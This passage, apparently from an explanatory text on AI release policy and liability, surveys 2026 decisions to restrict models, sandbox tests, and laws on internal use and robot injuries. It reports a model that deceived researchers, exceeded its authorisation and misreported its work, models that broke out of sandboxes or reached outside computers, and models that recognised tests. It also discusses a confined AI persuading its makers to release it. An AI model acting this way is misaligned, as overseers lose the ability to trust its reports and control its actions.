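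In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed that researchers first create advanced AI inside simulated worlds, watch how it behaved there, and then decide whether it was safe to give it access to the real one. He thought even an imperfect version of this approach was almost certainly safer than starting with AI in a physical body, since a robot can hurt people directly and may compete with them for space and energy.

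Chalmers did not believe that perfect confinement was possible. People have to observe a system to learn anything from it, and whatever they observe can influence them. A very intelligent system that could talk to its makers might persuade them to release it, for example by describing the diseases it could cure. To prevent this, the makers would also have to keep information about people out of the simulation, because a system that could read human writing could work out how human minds work and use that knowledge.

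Developers of language models gave up this second precaution from the start by training their models on enormous amounts of human writing. Chalmers expected his method to help mainly with early systems that were not yet much more intelligent than people. He also suggested building systems that were strongly averse to creating successors, so that researchers could study each generation before allowing the next. Anthropic takes a much milder form of this precaution by waiting 14 days before letting a new model help with AI research.

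When OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, it published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had found no strong evidence of misuse. Two young researchers had already published their own copy of the full-size model in August, so a longer delay would have achieved little.

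Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, planned a far longer delay. It intended to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people, because Sutskever wanted to protect the research from commercial pressure. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025, although it had no product, which shows that a laboratory can raise a lot of money without customers. That valuation is less than half of what Anthropic has to pay for computing in a single year.

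Sutskever later became more favourable to gradual release. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually. He had come to think it important for people to see powerful AI in use, because they find it hard to imagine. He also said his company's plan might change if superintelligence took a long time to develop.

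### What developers held back in 2026

The first major case of the year was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic limited to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Axios at first reported about 40 organisations, and TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) later reported about 150, so the group probably grew.

General customers waited about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, in June. Mythos itself stayed restricted, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), software checks each request to Fable 5.2, the November version, and blocks most biology research and dangerous security tasks,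 such as writing code that exploits a flaw. An older Claude model answers the blocked requests instead. Mythos 5.2, also from November, is for vetted organisations and has fewer of these limits.

Both the filters and the vetting became less restrictive. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version, although Anthropic says its protection is as strong as before. Business customers outside the vetting programme can now use Mythos 5.2 through a separate product that scans their code for flaws. On 30 November, Anthropic opened Mythos to security teams in the American public sector, according to its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

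The remaining gap in ability is fairly small, at least on one of Anthropic's own tests. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, while Opus 5.5, a model in general release, found 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. Customers can't switch those safeguards off, so the gap is wider in practice.

OpenAI took a similar approach in September to GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful use and released the model anyway. Customers in its Daybreak programme and a selected group received it before subscribers in general, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

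OpenAI cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, before release. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. In internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed the decision. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways and avoided fewer tasks, but was not good enough at staying within its authorisation or telling users what it had done.

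These faults also made GPT-6.1 a worse product. OpenAI expected it to need less human help than its predecessor, but customers can't leave a system unsupervised if it exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. Dropping the model probably also cost OpenAI less than it seemed, because the company had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after confirming that it had dropped GPT-6.1.

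InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, both reached the Critical level for hacking. Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a "High" rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI increased monitoring, tightened its filters and sold both models to ordinary subscribers in November, even though one of the ratings had been new in September.

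| Model | What the developer limited | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Access for anyone outside selected organisations | Ability to find security flaws | About two months until a filtered version; full version still restricted at the end of November |
| GPT-6 Astra | Harmful hacking tasks | Critical hacking ability | Successor has stricter filters |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Any public release | Exceeded its authorisation and misreported its work | Never released; successor followed after 50 days |

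OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models in September. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that it resumed on 1 October. During 2026, AI systems that were still in testing or training reached outside computers without permission, so keeping a system in the laboratory does not guarantee that it has no effect outside. In response, OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access and will continue to do so until it considers its safeguards adequate, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

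### Can a test be trusted?

The example at the start assumed a test that catches 90% of faults, but nobody knows the real figure for a frontier model. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment for testing. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

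That is a large improvement, but Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 were also more likely than other recent Claude models to voice a suspicion that they were being tested. A model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may behave differently in real use. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models harder to predict. It also monitors training, reviews records of internal use and examines the models' inner workings. Three outside organisations tested the model before release.

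In the example, a developer that bears all the harm should still test first if the test catches half of the faulty models, because testing first is then worth 48.4 and releasing now is worth 38. If the test catches only a quarter, testing first is worth 33.4, so the delay loses more value than the test saves. The developer would then do better to improve the test than to wait longer for the same one.

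### Rules that reach inside the laboratory

Product law mostly applies when a company sells something. If a law imposes duties only at that point, it gives a developer another reason to keep a system in-house.

The European Union's AI Act is partly a law of this kind. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. According to its introductory text, a model used only for a company's internal processes is not on the market, provided it isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that only helped with its maker's research might therefore fall outside these duties. It is debatable whether they would apply to a model that wrote most of the code for a product on sale.

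California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers internal use more directly. Its main duties apply to companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally will evade their control. They must also send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if an incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage.

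The Californian law requires developers to report on internal use, but not to get permission for it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In October 2026, Anthropic was taking in that much every six and a half minutes. The risk of losing customers or investors after a public violation is probably a stronger incentive to comply than the fine.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone?

The law on injuries from machines is much older and clearer. In the United States, an employee injured by a robot at work normally claims on the employer's workers' compensation insurance. The insurer pays whether or not the employer was careless, and in return the employee usually can't sue the employer, but can still sue the robot's manufacturer. In 1979 a robot killed a worker, Robert Williams, at a Ford plant in Michigan, and a jury later ordered the robot's manufacturer, Litton Industries, to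 pay his family $10 million.

These rules make it somewhat easier to use robots in-house than to sell them. A company that tests its humanoids in its own factory mostly risks injuring employees, whose claims its insurance covers. Once it sells the same robots for homes, it can face lawsuits from customers, their children and their visitors.

A new European Union directive on product liability applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it was not careless, and the directive counts software as a product. If the technology is too complex for a victim to prove that a robot was defective, a court can presume that it was, provided the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer remains responsible for software updates under its control, so a robot that was safe when it left the factory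 can still lead to a claim years later.

Whether this prevents mass production depends on how often robots hurt people. Suppose a maker has 100,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year, and a serious injury costs $2 million.

| Serious injuries | Injuries per year | Cost per robot per year | Cost per robot hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 million hours | 40 | $800 | $0.20 |
| One per million hours | 400 | $8,000 | $2 |
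| One per 100,000 hours | 4,000 | $80,000 | $20 |

In the earlier worked example, a robot hour cost $11.75 with supervision. Liability would add little to the price of the safest robots in this table but would make the most dangerous ones uneconomic. A developer or its insurer can estimate these costs from experience, because robots usually injure one person at a time. The exception is a faulty software update, which could make all 100,000 robots dangerous on the same day.

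An AI model that helps criminals attack thousands of companies is harder to insure than a robot. Insurers have little experience of such losses, which could all happen at once and exceed what any developer can pay. It can also be hard to divide the blame between the developer and the criminal. Liability therefore gives robot makers a fairly good reason to test their products, but it gives AI developers a weaker reason to test for the worst cases.

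### A safe way to stop a walking robot

Safety standards set out what a buyer should check before people work near a machine, and courts and insurers often refer to them. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, relies on being able to stop the robot. An ordinary robot arm has a fixed base, so it is safe once its motors stop and its brakes hold it still. A two-legged humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on someone nearby.

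The International Organization for Standardization has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. It has to cover problems that ordinary robot arms don't have, such as how a robot can lower itself to the ground before it switches off and how much space people must leave in case it falls.

Until a safety standard for walking robots is complete, factories can keep people away from them, which families can't easily do at home. The lack of an agreed standard is therefore more likely to delay humanoids in homes than in warehouses. It also favours robots with a wide, wheeled base, which can stop without falling over.

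### What only real use reveals

Defenders of gradual release argue that a laboratory can't find every fault by itself. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 100,000 uses. A test of 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of revealing it. If the developer gives the model to 1,000 customers who each use it 1,000 times, the mistake will almost certainly appear, probably about ten times.

This gradual release is sensible if ten such mistakes do limited damage. If a single mistake could cause the loss of 3,000 in the first example, customers would discover the fault only when the disaster happened. The argument also depends on the developer noticing the mistakes and being able to correct them. It is therefore strongest for models that run on the developer's servers and for faults that are frequent but minor.

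Giving selected users access can provide some of the same information at lower risk. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said his organisation had used successive Claude models throughout 2026 to make its Firefox browser more secure. Each round left fewer and subtler flaws, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's rate of discovery. Mozilla would have found many of the flaws later, perhaps after criminals did, if Anthropic had kept these models in-house, and it would have had no head start if Anthropic had released them to everyone at once. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes wider access as a way to help more teams with defence.

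But a head start is useful only until attackers get a model as capable. If another company publishes one after three months, software makers have three months to find and fix flaws. Hospitals and small firms often install fixes slowly, so they may benefit less than Mozilla.

### Restraint by one company or by several

A company that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, leaving it with less money for safety research and less influence over how others behave. Developers have used this argument to explain why they build systems they consider dangerous. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, and it is difficult to refute because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developers had stopped.

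In February 2026, Anthropic moved partly in this direction when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which bases its required safeguards on what its models can do. Semafor reported at the time that the company had dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the first example, this amounts to testing when the result would be 72.4 and releasing when it would be 33.2.

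Seven months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for collective restraint in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these steps without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the general aim and promised to match that commitment.

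The evaluators matter because companies can't keep an agreement they can't check. A laboratory could announce a pause and secretly keep training a model, since its customers and rivals can't see what its chips are doing. A permanent on-site evaluator would make this much harder to hide, as long as the company could not choose which projects the evaluator saw.

An agreement would also be easier to maintain if the companies bore most of the harm they caused. Suppose two developers face the choices in the first example. If each bears all the harm from its own model, each can expect 72.4 if both test but only 38 from releasing early, so neither gains by breaking the agreement. If each bears only a tenth of the harm, releasing early is worth 92 and testing 77.8. Both would then want to break the agreement even if they trusted each other, so somebody would have to punish the company that released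 first.

Gries and Naudé concluded that AGI would cost too much for most private firms, so only a small number of large companies and governments could develop it. This is one reason for optimism about coordination, because an agreement among five developers is easier to reach and monitor than one among 500. But the agreement would have to include developers in both the United States and China, and competitors who agree to delay their products may also need permission under competition law.

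So far the two leading American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed more on the principle of slowing AI development than on how fast to proceed. Bloomberg notes that both had said slowing down would make sense, but describes them as competing fiercely for business customers. Their November releases came eight days apart, and OpenAI advertised that its model had beaten Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.
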